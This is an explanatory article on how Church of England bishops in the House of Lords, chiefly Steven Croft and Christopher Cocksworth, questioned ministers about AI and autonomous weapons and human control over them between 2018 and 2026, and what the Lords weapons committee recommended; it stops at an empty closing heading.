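# Church of England bishops in the House of Lords on AI and autonomous weapons

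## Who are the bishops in the House of Lords, and what is the dispute over autonomous weapons?

The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the United Kingdom Parliament. Its members revise laws, question ministers and investigate public policy. Twenty-six of them are archbishops and bishops of the Church of England, known as the Lords Spiritual. Since 2017 several of these bishops have spoken in the House about artificial intelligence (AI), and a few have spoken about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target with little or no human intervention.

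Bishops and ministers agree that a person must remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but they disagree about what that person must be doing when it fires. In 2022 Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, asked ministers to promise that someone would be supervising whenever a decision to kill was made. Ministers said that setting the weapon's limits beforehand can be enough.

### How the bishops come to sit, and for whom they speak

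Every bishop of an English diocese had a seat until 1847, when Parliament capped the number of seats at 26 as the number of dioceses began to grow, according to Connell's *Prelates as part-time Parliamentarians* (2017). Five seats belong to the archbishops of Canterbury and York and the bishops of London, Durham and Winchester. The other 21 go to the longest-serving diocesan bishops, although an Act of 2015 lets women take seats ahead of longer-serving men. Bishops lose their seats when they leave their dioceses, which they must do by age 70, according to the *Lords Spiritual* page on the Church in Parliament website. Christopher Cocksworth served on the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems as Bishop of Coventry, but he had left Coventry by the time the House debated the committee's report in April 2024, so he could not take part.

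The bishops sit as independents. They have a Convenor, who represents them to the parties, but no leader and no whip to tell them how to vote. Connell interviewed seven serving or former Lords Spiritual and a senior Church official, and all eight insisted on this independence. The official told him that bishops "are not a bloc". One bishop spoke of "a strong anti-whip", meaning that bishops are wary of turning up in numbers and seeming to pack the benches.

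A bishop who wants to change weapons policy has to do it by persuasion, because bishops' votes have rarely changed results. The figures on this are old. In 2007 Theos, a think tank on religion and society, looked at the divisions (formal votes) in which bishops took part under Margaret Thatcher, and found that six or more voted together in just 4% of them. It also cited a later count by Meg Russell and Maria Sciara, in which bishops' votes changed the result in four of 806 divisions.

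A bishop's speech does not commit the Church either. Connell's official said that bishops are not in the House as its "corporate representatives", and even on assisted dying, where the Church comes close to having a line, nobody can stop a bishop from breaking it. Bishops do sometimes speak for the whole bench, as the Bishop of Hereford did in September 2026 on the size of the House, in a speech printed in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford expresses support of the Bishops Benches* (2026). When Helen-Ann Hartley, Bishop of Newcastle, spoke on weapons in 2024, she did not claim to speak for the bench, only for herself and for Cocksworth, who she hoped would not mind.

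### How they prepare, and what they can do

Most Lords Spiritual attend the House for only a small part of the year. Connell puts their average attendance in 2010–12 at 19% of sitting days. Nearly all are on duty for a period each year, usually about two weeks, when they read the prayers that open each sitting and cover debates where a contribution from the Church seems wanted. Before this period, the Church's Parliamentary Unit goes through the upcoming business with them and suggests where to speak.

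Bishops also volunteer to lead on one or two subjects, and Croft led on AI. Christian Today's *Bishop issues 10 commandments of artificial intelligence* described him as the Church's lead on the subject while he was sitting on the Lords' first AI committee. Simon Cross, a theologian and former airline pilot, helped him. According to a speaker's biography in Politecnico di Torino's *Are Machines of Loving Grace Really Possible?* (2026), Cross worked on AI for both the Bishop of Oxford and the parliamentary unit, and briefed all 26 bishops on AI policy and legislation. Croft thanked him as "my researcher" in his farewell speech of July 2026, which the diocese published as *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*. Two bishops who make the same point about AI may therefore have read the same briefing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

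Three procedures matter for what follows:

- **Written question.** A member can get the Government's position into the official record this way, but cannot press the minister on the spot if the answer is narrow.
- **Select committee.** Its members can question ministers and experts for months and publish recommendations, which the Government answers but need not accept.
- **Take-note debate.** Members use it to draw the Government's attention to their concerns, as UK Parliament's *UK position on foreign affairs debated in the Lords* (2024) puts it of general debates, and a minister replies, but the House decides nothing about policy.

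Bishops rarely get committee places. Connell found them on only three of the 32 principal committees in the Parliament elected in 2015. Two later served on committees about AI. Croft sat on the general Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2018. UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry* lists Cocksworth as a member of the AI in Weapon Systems Committee from 31 January to 6 November 2023. The transcript *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records him as present on 7 September 2023, when the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December.

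### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) can "select, detect and engage targets with little or no human intervention", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*. The Government has declined to adopt an official definition. The phrase "little or no" is broad, and Army Technology reported that the Lords committee recognised a range from weapons that operate without any human involvement to semi-autonomous ones that need a person to launch the attack.

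A remotely piloted drone differs from an AWS because a human pilot, who may be a continent away, watches the camera feed, picks the target and fires. The same aircraft would become an AWS if software picked the target and fired. Debates about AI move easily between the two. In June 2026 Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, cited an estimate that drones had caused 96% of Russian battlefield casualties in Ukraine that March, a figure recorded in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026). The estimate does not show how many of those drones chose their own targets.

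Software that only recommends targets is a different case because a person still decides whether to attack. Hartley discussed such software in 2024, citing a database of 37,000 potential targets and an intelligence officer who said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement*, 2024). The danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. An officer who approves every name on a list after a glance is deciding very little. But a treaty against autonomous weapons that used the definition above would not cover that officer's software.

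### Two standards of human control

Suppose a warship carries a gun that its own radar and software can aim and fire. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If the radar picks it up 30 kilometres out, the crew has less than 20 seconds to respond.

With live supervision, the software tracks the missile and an officer approves the shot, or at least watches and can call it off. With limits set in advance, the captain decides what the gun may shoot at, for example anything faster than sound that is heading for the ship and within 20 kilometres, until the end of the watch. Within those limits, the gun fires by itself. People have still chosen the kind of target, the area and the hours, and an ordinary airliner falls outside the limits because it flies slower than sound. The crew lose effective control if they leave the gun on indefinitely, with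 limits so loose or software so poorly understood that nobody could predict what it would hit or stop it in time.

If the system is used on land to attack people, live supervision works much as before, with an officer looking at each person on the screen and deciding whether to attack. Limits set in advance give far less control. A commander might allow attacks on anyone carrying a rifle in a certain valley between midnight and dawn. A very fast object closing on a warship is almost certainly a missile, but a man with a rifle in a valley could be a soldier, a shepherd, or a soldier trying to surrender, and nobody is watching to tell which. If the limits cover a whole city for a month, and the software picks out "fighters" by patterns its users cannot inspect, the officer who set the limits no longer has effective control.

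People who want these weapons restricted usually ask for *meaningful human control*, meaning that a person must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. They disagree about how much control is enough. Some could accept the ship's gun within tight limits, but it is hard to see how the valley example would meet the requirement.

The Government's standard is *context-appropriate human involvement*. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, explained it to Croft in written answers collected in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022). She wrote that the involvement could be real-time supervision or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". Her example was a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where a defensive system might have to fire faster than a human could react.

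This argument is persuasive for ships, but the standard applied beyond ships and missiles. Under Goldie's wording, a commander who set parameters for a weapon aimed at people could also meet the standard with nobody watching when the weapon fired, provided the attack was lawful and someone was clearly responsible. A strict reading of meaningful human control would forbid that. The two sides can sound closer than they are because Goldie also used the word "meaningful", alongside "context-appropriate".

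### The just war terms

When bishops judge these weapons, they often draw on the just war tradition, a body of moral thought, largely Christian in origin, that goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. It covers when a state may go to war, how its forces may fight, and how they should end the war so that the peace is just. Autonomous weapons mostly raise questions about how to fight, where two rules apply. *Discrimination* requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Both rules are also part of international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. The ship's gun raises few problems under either rule, because it fires at missiles over open sea, where civilians are not usually nearby. In the valley, discrimination depends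 on recognising the shepherd as a civilian, and proportionality on weighing his life against what the attack would gain. In March 2024, Martin Seeley, Bishop of St Edmundsbury and Ipswich, addressed the general problem of how to keep applying "moral principles surrounding war" as circumstances change (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of St Edmundsbury and Ipswich speaks on use of armed force*, 2024).

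### Who said what

Croft at first thought the problem was remote. In a 2018 speech published by the Diocese of Oxford, he told the House that killer robots and conscious machines were "a generation away and probably more". Four years later he was calling for a UN treaty, as reported in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022).

By 2026 Croft's attention had moved away from autonomous weapons. That June, Sarah Mullally, the Archbishop of Canterbury, opened a debate on AI and society. Her speech, as published by the Archbishop of Canterbury (2026), mentions war once, in a question. Croft's speech that day, in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI* (2026), was about jobs. It was a Conservative peer, Baroness Helic, who pressed the Government on international controls for autonomous weapons, as UK Defence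 Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns* (2026) reported.

| Date | Bishop | Occasion | On weapons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Steven Croft, Oxford | Debate on the general AI committee's report | Put killer robots a generation or more away | Diocese of Oxford |
| 25 May 2022 | Croft | Debate on AI | Called for a UN treaty | Church in Parliament |
| Summer 2022 | Croft | Three written questions | Asked about supervision, ethics and a treaty | Church in Parliament |
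| January–November 2023 | Christopher Cocksworth, Coventry | AI in Weapon Systems Committee | Served as a member | UK Parliament |
| 5 March 2024 | Martin Seeley, St Edmundsbury and Ipswich | Foreign affairs debate | Spoke on the ethics of war and raised military AI | Church in Parliament |
| 19 April 2024 | Helen-Ann Hartley, Newcastle | Debate on *Proceed with Caution* | Wanted human responsibility attached to each action | Church in Parliament |
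| 5 June 2026 | Sarah Mullally, Canterbury | Her own debate on AI and society | Asked about the "implications for warfare" | Archbishop of Canterbury |
| 5 June 2026 | Croft | The same debate | Nothing; spoke on work | Church in Parliament |
| July 2026 | Croft | His last speech in the Lords | Nothing; spoke on national sovereignty over AI | Diocese of Oxford |

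## What did Steven Croft ask for, and how did ministers answer?

Croft first addressed weapons as part of a set of general principles for AI. While serving on the Lords Select Committee on AI in 2017–18, he published ten "commandments", mostly about fairness, data, education and work. The ninth, as Christian Today printed it, was that "the autonomous power to hurt or destroy should never be vested" in AI. The committee cut the list to five principles in its report of April 2018. The fifth denied AI the power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", according to Church Times' *Artificial Intelligence needs ethics, says Bishop Croft* (2018). The committee's chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, credited Croft with proposing the five principles in a 2026 speech that Church in Parliament reprinted.

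The fifth principle widened the ninth commandment by adding "deceive" but narrowed it by adding "human beings". Read literally, the ninth commandment would bar a ship's gun from shooting down a missile by itself. The fifth principle would not, because it protects only people. This difference mattered four years later, when the Government cited that kind of gun to defend its policy.

The committee also criticised the Government's definition of an autonomous weapon as out of step with most other NATO countries and warned of an "ill-considered drift" towards using such weapons, Holyrood reported. At the time, the Government used the term only for systems that could understand a commander's intent. Matt Hancock, the digital minister, said existing international humanitarian law was sufficient.

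### From a distant risk to a treaty

In a November 2018 speech published by the Diocese of Oxford, Croft said killer robots were a generation or more away. He said that they had kept him awake at night when he first took up the subject, along with conscious machines and artificial general intelligence, but that his stock image of AI had since changed from the Terminator to the supermarket loyalty card. He still asked ministers to affirm the five principles, including the fifth.

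His forecast was hard to reconcile with his own committee's complaint. Killer robots were a generation away if the term meant machines that understand a commander's intentions, as the Government's definition required, but a drone can attack whatever matches a stored picture without that understanding.

On 25 May 2022 Croft went through the five principles again, and on the fifth he called autonomous weapons "a major piece of unfinished business" in both the 2018 report and its follow-up. He wanted a UN treaty "to limit the deployment of killer robots of all kinds", as Church in Parliament printed it, and hoped Britain would take a leading role in governing research. He did not mention his earlier forecast, and the only reason he gave for urgency was that the capability to use AI in war was "developing all the time". He now treated autonomous weapons as a present problem and no longer grouped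 them with conscious machines.

Other peers had raised autonomous weapons before Croft did. In November 2021 Lord West told the House that engineers were already making autonomous drones the size of his hand that could identify a person by their face and kill them (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay replied for the Government in May 2022. Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022) shows that on weapons he answered Lord Browne of Ladyton rather than Croft, and did not directly address the treaty. He said that states had not agreed on a definition and that Britain was working to "build norms" through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. He promised a new policy that summer.

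### Would someone be supervising?

The Ministry of Defence published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, three weeks later, on 15 June 2022. Ministers declined to rule out AI in weapons but required context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. They added that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them. They also wrote that insisting on real-time supervision might be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance".

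Croft responded with three written questions. Baroness Goldie answered them on 4 August 2022, according to Parallel Parliament (2022), although the Church's website dates the answers to 5 September.

Croft tabled his question about supervision on 21 July, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). He asked when supervision would count as a constraint, and whether ministers would promise that British weapons would "remain under human supervision" whenever a decision to take a human life was made.

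Goldie answered the first half of Croft's question with the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, but made no promise on the second half. The same example appears in the policy paper right after the sentence Croft had quoted, so he had presumably read it and thought it left his question open.

To show that Croft's promise would be too restrictive, Goldie needed a case where it would be right to let a weapon kill a person unsupervised. Shooting down a hypersonic missile is not such a case, because nobody is aboard. She could have promised supervision for every attack on people and still let the ship's gun fire by itself. Even campaigners might have accepted that. Lord Hamilton, a Conservative who sat on the later weapons committee, said in the 2024 debate that he had asked Stop Killer Robots about Phalanx, the Royal Navy's automatic defensive gun, and that they told the committee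 their case did not apply to it (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

Goldie had better arguments available than her missile example. A gun set to fire at anything fast and incoming could hit an aircraft with a pilot in it, so a promise covering every death would be hard to keep even at sea. Jamming is a more serious difficulty. Earl Attlee, who did not want Britain to go willingly towards fully autonomous weapons, pointed out in the same debate that each side in Ukraine tries to cut the other's contact with its drones. He argued that a country fighting for survival would have to let drones find and attack targets by themselves or risk losing the war. That is a real reason to refuse what Croft asked for, and unlike the missile example, it concerns killing people. But a minister who relied on it would have had to defend machines killing soldiers with nobody watching, which Goldie avoided by talking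 about missiles.

Her reply to Croft can fairly be read as a refusal, because she is unlikely to have missed his point by accident. In November 2021 three peers had asked her, in slightly different words, to confirm that a human would be involved in every decision to kill. She told one that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law and another that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. She repeated to the third that British forces do not use lethal systems "without context-appropriate human involvement".

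### The Red Cross's objection to targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in May 2021 that states rule out using autonomous weapons against people, partly because of the ethical problems this would raise. Croft asked what assessment ministers had made of those problems.

Goldie replied that ministers were "very aware" of the concerns, which she described as "potential misuse" of AI and uses that might break international law. She proposed a compendium of good practice, covering each stage of a weapon's life, to help states apply eleven principles that a UN expert group had already agreed. In the full text of her reply, in Church in Parliament, she did not assess whether a machine should select people as targets. "Misuse" is also an unfair description of the problem, because the Red Cross wanted states to give up targeting people in this way altogether, even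 with a weapon that worked exactly as its makers intended.

Campaigners had noticed the gap on the day the policy came out. Moyes (2022), in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, complained that ministers had not said whether machines could automatically fire on human beings. Richard Moyes runs Article 36, a campaign group on weapons, and was also a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel. The ministry acknowledged in an annex that it had not involved the panel in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which Croft was asking about.

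In November 2022 a member whom Parallel Parliament does not name put the Red Cross's recommendation to Goldie again. She was more specific this time, writing that systems that picked out people "based on only biometrics, and perceived gender, race, and age" were "very unlikely to comply" with humanitarian law. This is a real limit but a narrow one, since it would not cover a weapon set to attack anyone with a rifle in a valley. Her answer still addressed only the law, although the Red Cross had also raised ethics.

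A year later, the campaign group Article 36 (2023) cited the Government's reply to Croft's question in its evidence to the Lords weapons committee. It still asked ministers to explain what context-appropriate human involvement should entail.

### Can states ban what they have not defined?

In his remaining question, Croft asked whether ministers would support negotiations on a two-part treaty. The first part would prohibit weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and the second would regulate the rest to ensure meaningful human control. The drafting was shrewd because the first part used ministers' own words for weapons they had called unacceptable.

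Goldie said no, writing that humanitarian law was already robust and that, without international agreement on definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which could damage legitimate research.

The difficulty she described is real. Professor Noam Lubell told the weapons committee in 2023 that it was very hard to write a definition that left out existing weapons, some of them decades old. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, his examples include missiles that find their targets by radar. A carelessly worded ban could outlaw weapons that hardly anyone objects to. Lubell also said that even allies sometimes use different definitions. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute had counted 12 definitions from states and international bodies.

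But Croft had asked about negotiating a treaty, and negotiators can settle definitions during the talks. Britain has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose drafters had to decide what counted as a cluster munition. Insisting on an agreed definition before supporting talks means asking for one of their main results in advance.

Ministers also rely on the category of fully autonomous weapons when they say that Britain has none, since that claim requires some idea of what one is. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government said it meant weapons operating "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. That is very close to the class of weapons Croft had wanted to prohibit two years earlier.

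The objection does apply to Croft in one respect, because the phrase he borrowed from the Government is vague. Moyes thought context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything", and a treaty that prohibited only weapons without it would let each government decide what its own context required. To have any force, a ban would need to require what Moyes found missing from the policy: control over how long and across what area a weapon operates, and users who understand what will make it attack. Negotiators could write those requirements into a treaty without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the weapons committee, also thought a future-proofed definition was possible.

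The lack of a definition is therefore a poor reason to refuse to negotiate, though it does call for careful drafting. A stronger objection, which Goldie did not raise in her reply to Croft, would have been that countries willing to break a treaty would gain an advantage over those that kept it. The Earl of Erroll made a version of this argument in 2024, noting that some important countries had stayed out of the cluster munitions convention.

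Someone other than Croft appears to have asked two similar follow-up questions on the policy, HL2087 and HL2089. Parallel Parliament's list of his questions to the Ministry of Defence includes neither. One was about how ministers would deal with global governance, which they had called "a difficult task". According to Parallel Parliament, Goldie's answer of 20 September was largely a list of international forums. The other was about whether what Goldie had told the House in 2021 was compatible with a defence minister's remark that autonomy was increasingly the key to "overwhelming force". She answered, according to Parallel Parliament, that context-appropriate human involvement would be essential and that people are "good at doing the right things".

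### What he told the all-party group

Croft gave his reasons most fully on 7 September 2022, to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. All-party groups are informal groups that members of both Houses set up around a shared interest, often with outside money and staff, and ministers do not have to reply to what they publish. Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired this one, and its supporters included Deloitte and Ernst & Young. *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (Big Innovation Centre, 2022) prints Croft's statement in full alongside a rapporteur's summary.

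Croft, who described himself as a non-specialist, began with a verse from Isaiah in which God posts sentinels on the walls of Jerusalem who are never silent. He said Parliament should keep watch over lethal autonomous weapons in the same way, and more vigorously than it had so far. He worried about the gap between what the weapons could do and what the public knew. Over generations, he said, people had debated declaring war, nuclear deterrence and chemical weapons and reached a fairly sophisticated consensus. The public had reached no such consensus about letting an AI decide to use lethal force, and military secrecy made it harder to start that debate.

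Croft wanted the Government to be more open about its intentions and the guidance it would give on deployment, but he did not want designs published. He pointed out that people can discuss whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an emergency without seeing the manufacturer's technology. The comparison is a good response to Goldie's replies, because whether a machine may kill a person unsupervised is a question of policy that a minister could answer without revealing how any weapon works.

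Croft said that letting an algorithm choose the target of lethal force "fundamentally shifts the ethical frame", and that for many people human dignity set a boundary here. But he conceded that delegation to machines was "a sliding scale" with no absolute line, running from remotely operated weapons through defensive systems under human control to fully autonomous ones. The rapporteur's summary omits this concession, which makes Croft sound more categorical than he was.

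The concession matters because the fifth principle, that AI must never have the power to hurt people, is absolute. If delegation comes in degrees, somebody has to say how much is too much, and Croft did not. He ended by asking for "a coherent treaty to ban some uses of AI in warfare", without listing the uses. This was narrower than his call in May for limits on killer robots "of all kinds", and easier to defend, but it left the hardest part of the drafting to others.

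Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told the same meeting that states should regulate a process rather than a type of machine. In that process, an activated system compares sensor data with a target profile and applies force without human intervention. Her definition would also cover some old missiles, but a two-part treaty like the one Croft had described to Goldie could regulate those without banning them.

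Croft also said that AI was likely to be more effective as a weapon against non-combatants, and that the evidence so far indicated this, though he cited none. The next speaker, Daniel Clarke, suggested instead that autonomy in weapons was decades old and had made war less dangerous for civilians. Clarke was head of applied research at Rebellion Defence, a defence technology company, and had been a scientific adviser to British forces in Afghanistan. He said that in the Second World War thousands of bombers a night had dropped explosives on cities almost indiscriminately. Weapons with autonomous guidance, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile, which forces have used since the 1990s, could hit targets much more precisely and with less risk of indiscriminate damage.

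This is a fair reply to Croft's claim about non-combatants, but it does not answer his main objection. People choose a Tomahawk's target before they launch it, and the guidance steers the missile there. Better steering may well save civilians, but that does not show that software should choose whom to attack. Clarke, whose company stood to sell the technology, also argued that whichever country developed it best would gain an advantage over its adversaries. Yet he agreed with Croft that Britain should lead on ethical standards, and wanted it to buy only technology that met them. He thought such standards would make weapons more effective, because engineers would have to think harder about what they wanted a weapon to do.

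### After 2022

Croft then largely left the subject. On 24 July 2023, while the Lords weapons committee was at work, he spoke in a debate on advanced AI, directly after Lord Houghton, a member of that committee. He argued that ethics had to come before risk assessment and regulation, and he asked ministers to commit to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it. He wanted the principle as a counterweight to "the unrestrained development of technology" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate*, 2023). He did not mention weapons, although the principle would have supported his case for a weapons treaty.

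Croft also did not speak when the House debated the weapons committee's report on 19 April 2024. Parallel Parliament shows that Helen-Ann Hartley was the only bishop who did. Bishops divide up this kind of work, so his silence does not mean he had changed his mind.

In September 2025 Croft came close to the subject of AI in war when he asked how the Government was joining up defence and industry against cyberattacks, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about use of AI in government work* (2025). He seems to have returned to it only once, in a single line on 19 May 2026. Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026) shows that he listed "the proliferation of AI in warfare" among public worries that also included jobs, chatbots and violence against women. But he pressed the minister that day on online safety, AI safety in general and laws on superintelligent AI.

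Croft made his last speech in the Lords in Baroness Kidron's debate on technology and national sovereignty, which the House of Lords Library (2026) dates to 23 July 2026. He said commercial pressure was driving AI forward too fast for public trust to grow, and asked where the brakes were. He could see only two. Each country could assert its sovereignty, with a clear standard for judging new developments and investments, and countries could act together. According to the transcript published by the Diocese of Oxford, he asked what the Government was doing to slow development "to a manageable pace" and to build a coalition.

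Croft, who in 2022 had wanted states to act together on weapons, now wanted them to act together on AI as a whole. Slowing the race to build more powerful AI would do little about the weapons he had warned of in 2022. The hand-sized drones that Lord West described in 2021 did not depend on more powerful AI.

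## What did the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems recommend, and what came of it?

The House of Lords appointed its AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, six months after Baroness Goldie answered Croft. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the earlier AI committee, suggested the inquiry, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Lord Lisvane, a peer with no party and a former clerk of the Commons Defence Committee, chaired it. The committee questioned 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. Lisvane wrote during the inquiry that the committee had 13 members and planned to visit research centres in Cambridge, Glasgow and Edinburgh. The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out on 1 December 2023.

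Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had submitted evidence, complained that the committee's members came entirely from the political and military establishment. They did include a former defence secretary (Lord Browne), a former defence minister (Lord Hamilton) and a former head of the armed forces (Lord Houghton). In the debate on the report, Houghton declared that he advised three companies with an interest in military AI (Hansard, 2024). He also said that the negativity about autonomous weapons had come from the witnesses, not the members. Even so, the committee told ministers that their record had not lived up to their promises, and ministers rejected some of its main proposals.

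### What Cocksworth asked

Christopher Cocksworth was the only bishop on the AI in Weapons Systems Committee. On 25 May 2023 he chaired a hearing in Lisvane's absence. According to the transcript, he began by asking what human control over machines means, then narrowed the question to automation bias. He admitted that he sometimes ignored his satnav altogether, which did not help, and at other times followed it when he suspected it was wrong. He asked whether this "bias to believe" was a big concern in weapons, and what could be done about it.

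Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, warned that drone pilots get tired, leave low-risk decisions to the machine, and are then unprepared when a high-risk situation suddenly arises. He also thought it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second. His answer raises a difficulty for Croft, who had wanted a human supervisor behind every decision to kill, because a supervisor who has watched the software get hundreds of targets right may approve the next one without really looking.

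Cocksworth then asked how anyone could keep meaningful control at such speed. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher, suggested "prior control", in which a person thinks through what might happen, tells the machine what to do in each case, and lets it go. This resembles Goldie's argument that setting a weapon's parameters can be enough, but van Diggelen added that the person must be able to anticipate how events might unfold and know how the machine would respond, and that the machine must not make a moral decision nobody had planned for. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles could probably meet these conditions, but a weapon sent to hunt riflemen in a valley would have difficulty, because its commander could not plan for every man it might meet.

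Witnesses were less sure what to do about automation bias. Van Diggelen thought designers could make a machine signal when it was uncertain, so that users would learn when to trust it. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee in June that eliminating the bias was "probably a pipe dream". The week before, she had accepted a bad correction from ChatGPT and put a bug into her own code. Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford philosopher, had told members in April that staff needed training and assurance that they were allowed to disagree with the machine.

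They also need time, because a warning light would not help an officer much in 20 seconds. Baroness Hodgson, another member, later cited reports that Israeli officers using the Lavender targeting system in Gaza had spent that long on each target.

Cocksworth had also asked Taddeo, who sat on the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, what power the panel's members had and whether the ministry's ethical principles were reaching policy and practice. According to the transcript from the AI in Weapons Systems Committee, Taddeo replied that the panel commented on drafts and officials took its comments seriously, but that it had no veto and had not discussed autonomous weapons. She wanted a separate board "with a stick" that could review or block what the ministry did.

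Cocksworth left the committee before its report was published. UK Parliament dates the end of his membership to 6 November 2023, 25 days before publication, while UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond* lists Houghton as a member until 23 November. Cocksworth's membership probably ended because he was leaving Coventry and so losing his seat in the Lords. He helped gather the evidence, but no passage of the report can safely be credited to him.

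### Human control and accountability

The committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and above all when it selects and attacks targets. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, this control is needed so that people remain moral agents and the weapon's use is lawful. The committee also wanted operators to have the "confidence and capacity to override decisions", which is the closest any of its 36 conclusions and recommendations comes to addressing automation bias.

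These proposals match what Cocksworth asked about in May, and a call to open up the ethics panel and widen its remit matches his question to Taddeo. But other members shared his concerns, and Browne had questioned Taddeo about the panel's secrecy just before Cocksworth spoke.

The committee did not go as far as Croft. It noted the Government's standard of context-appropriate human involvement without rejecting it, and said that a minimum level of control was hard to set because it depends on the system, its operator, and where and for how long it is used. None of the 36 points calls for live supervision of every lethal decision or for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although campaigners had pressed for a ban. Taniel Yusef, of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told members that people are much harder for software to recognise than large metal objects, and that even airport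 scanners have trouble with people.

Ministers replied in February 2024. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepts that accountability "can never be delegated to a machine". Ministers could easily concede this, since Goldie had said much the same in 2021. The response does not address Taddeo's fear that an officer might have to take responsibility for something they neither control nor understand. Establishing at a court martial who was in charge would not resolve this, because the officer would still have lacked control at the time.

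Ministers also promised meaningful human control, but "through context-appropriate human involvement", so in practice the promise depends on what they consider appropriate. They wrote that a weapon at sea or in high-speed air defence might warrant more autonomy than one in a complex urban environment. This was more detailed than Goldie's reply to Croft, which had mentioned only the ship, but it still set no minimum level of human involvement for weapons used in cities.

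### The argument over definitions

The committee proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have some independence in those functions. Members thought Britain needed a definition to make meaningful policy and take a full part in international talks.

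Clement-Jones gave another reason in the debate on 19 April 2024. Without a definition, he said, ministers can assert that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. Hamilton told the House that Phalanx, the Royal Navy's defensive gun, can run completely automatically, identifying targets and opening fire. In that mode it seems to meet the committee's definition, at least when it fires at a crewed aircraft. But under the Government's own test, context-appropriate human involvement, it does not count as fully autonomous as long as somebody has set suitable limits.

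Verity Coyle, a campaigner at Amnesty International, ran into the same difficulty. Hamilton asked her whether she would scrap Phalanx, pointing out that an attacking aircraft would have a person in it, and she said she would ban it if it targeted humans. Later in the hearing she said she had misspoken, and explained that Phalanx works within tight limits of time and space, can be switched off and does not learn. Her correction suggests that a definition need only describe what a weapon can do, with a separate rule for which uses are acceptable.

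Ministers refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapons. The UK Government argued that people in the debate tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that this threatened British defence interests at a time of war in Ukraine. Ministers also objected that the committee's wording covered systems based on what they could do, so a ban based on it could include weapons whose users never let them act autonomously.

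The committee wanted to prohibit only systems that could not comply with humanitarian law, so that objection does not apply to its proposal, though it would be sound against a ban on everything the committee called fully autonomous. The argument about a ban is also hard to reconcile with Goldie's answer to Croft. In 2022 ministers would not support a treaty because states had not agreed on definitions, and in 2024 they would not adopt a definition because it might lead to a treaty, so together the two arguments rule out starting on either.

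Lisvane told the House in April that he was "not convinced" and asked the minister whether there had been any change of mind. He gave qualified approval to the response as a whole. Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, thought the lack of a definition must make it harder to talk to allies and industry, and asked whether ministers would accept an agreed framework instead.

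Earl Attlee defended the Ministry of Defence, saying he was "relaxed" about its reluctance to adopt a definition because one might exclude unanticipated developments. That risk is a reason to revise a definition from time to time, and Browne had already said that even a provisional one would help.

Attlee was more persuasive on why a person should make the final decision. He imagined a drone finding an enemy armoured unit parked in the open without camouflage, its crews sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. The drone's software might detect only tanks, but an officer who had read that enemy morale was fragile would realise that the crews had given up and should not be attacked.

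The Earl of Minto, the defence minister, still opposed defining these weapons. He said that humanitarian law already governed them, so a definition would not strengthen their lawful use, and that hostile states could exploit one to hold back responsible states.

### A treaty by 2026?

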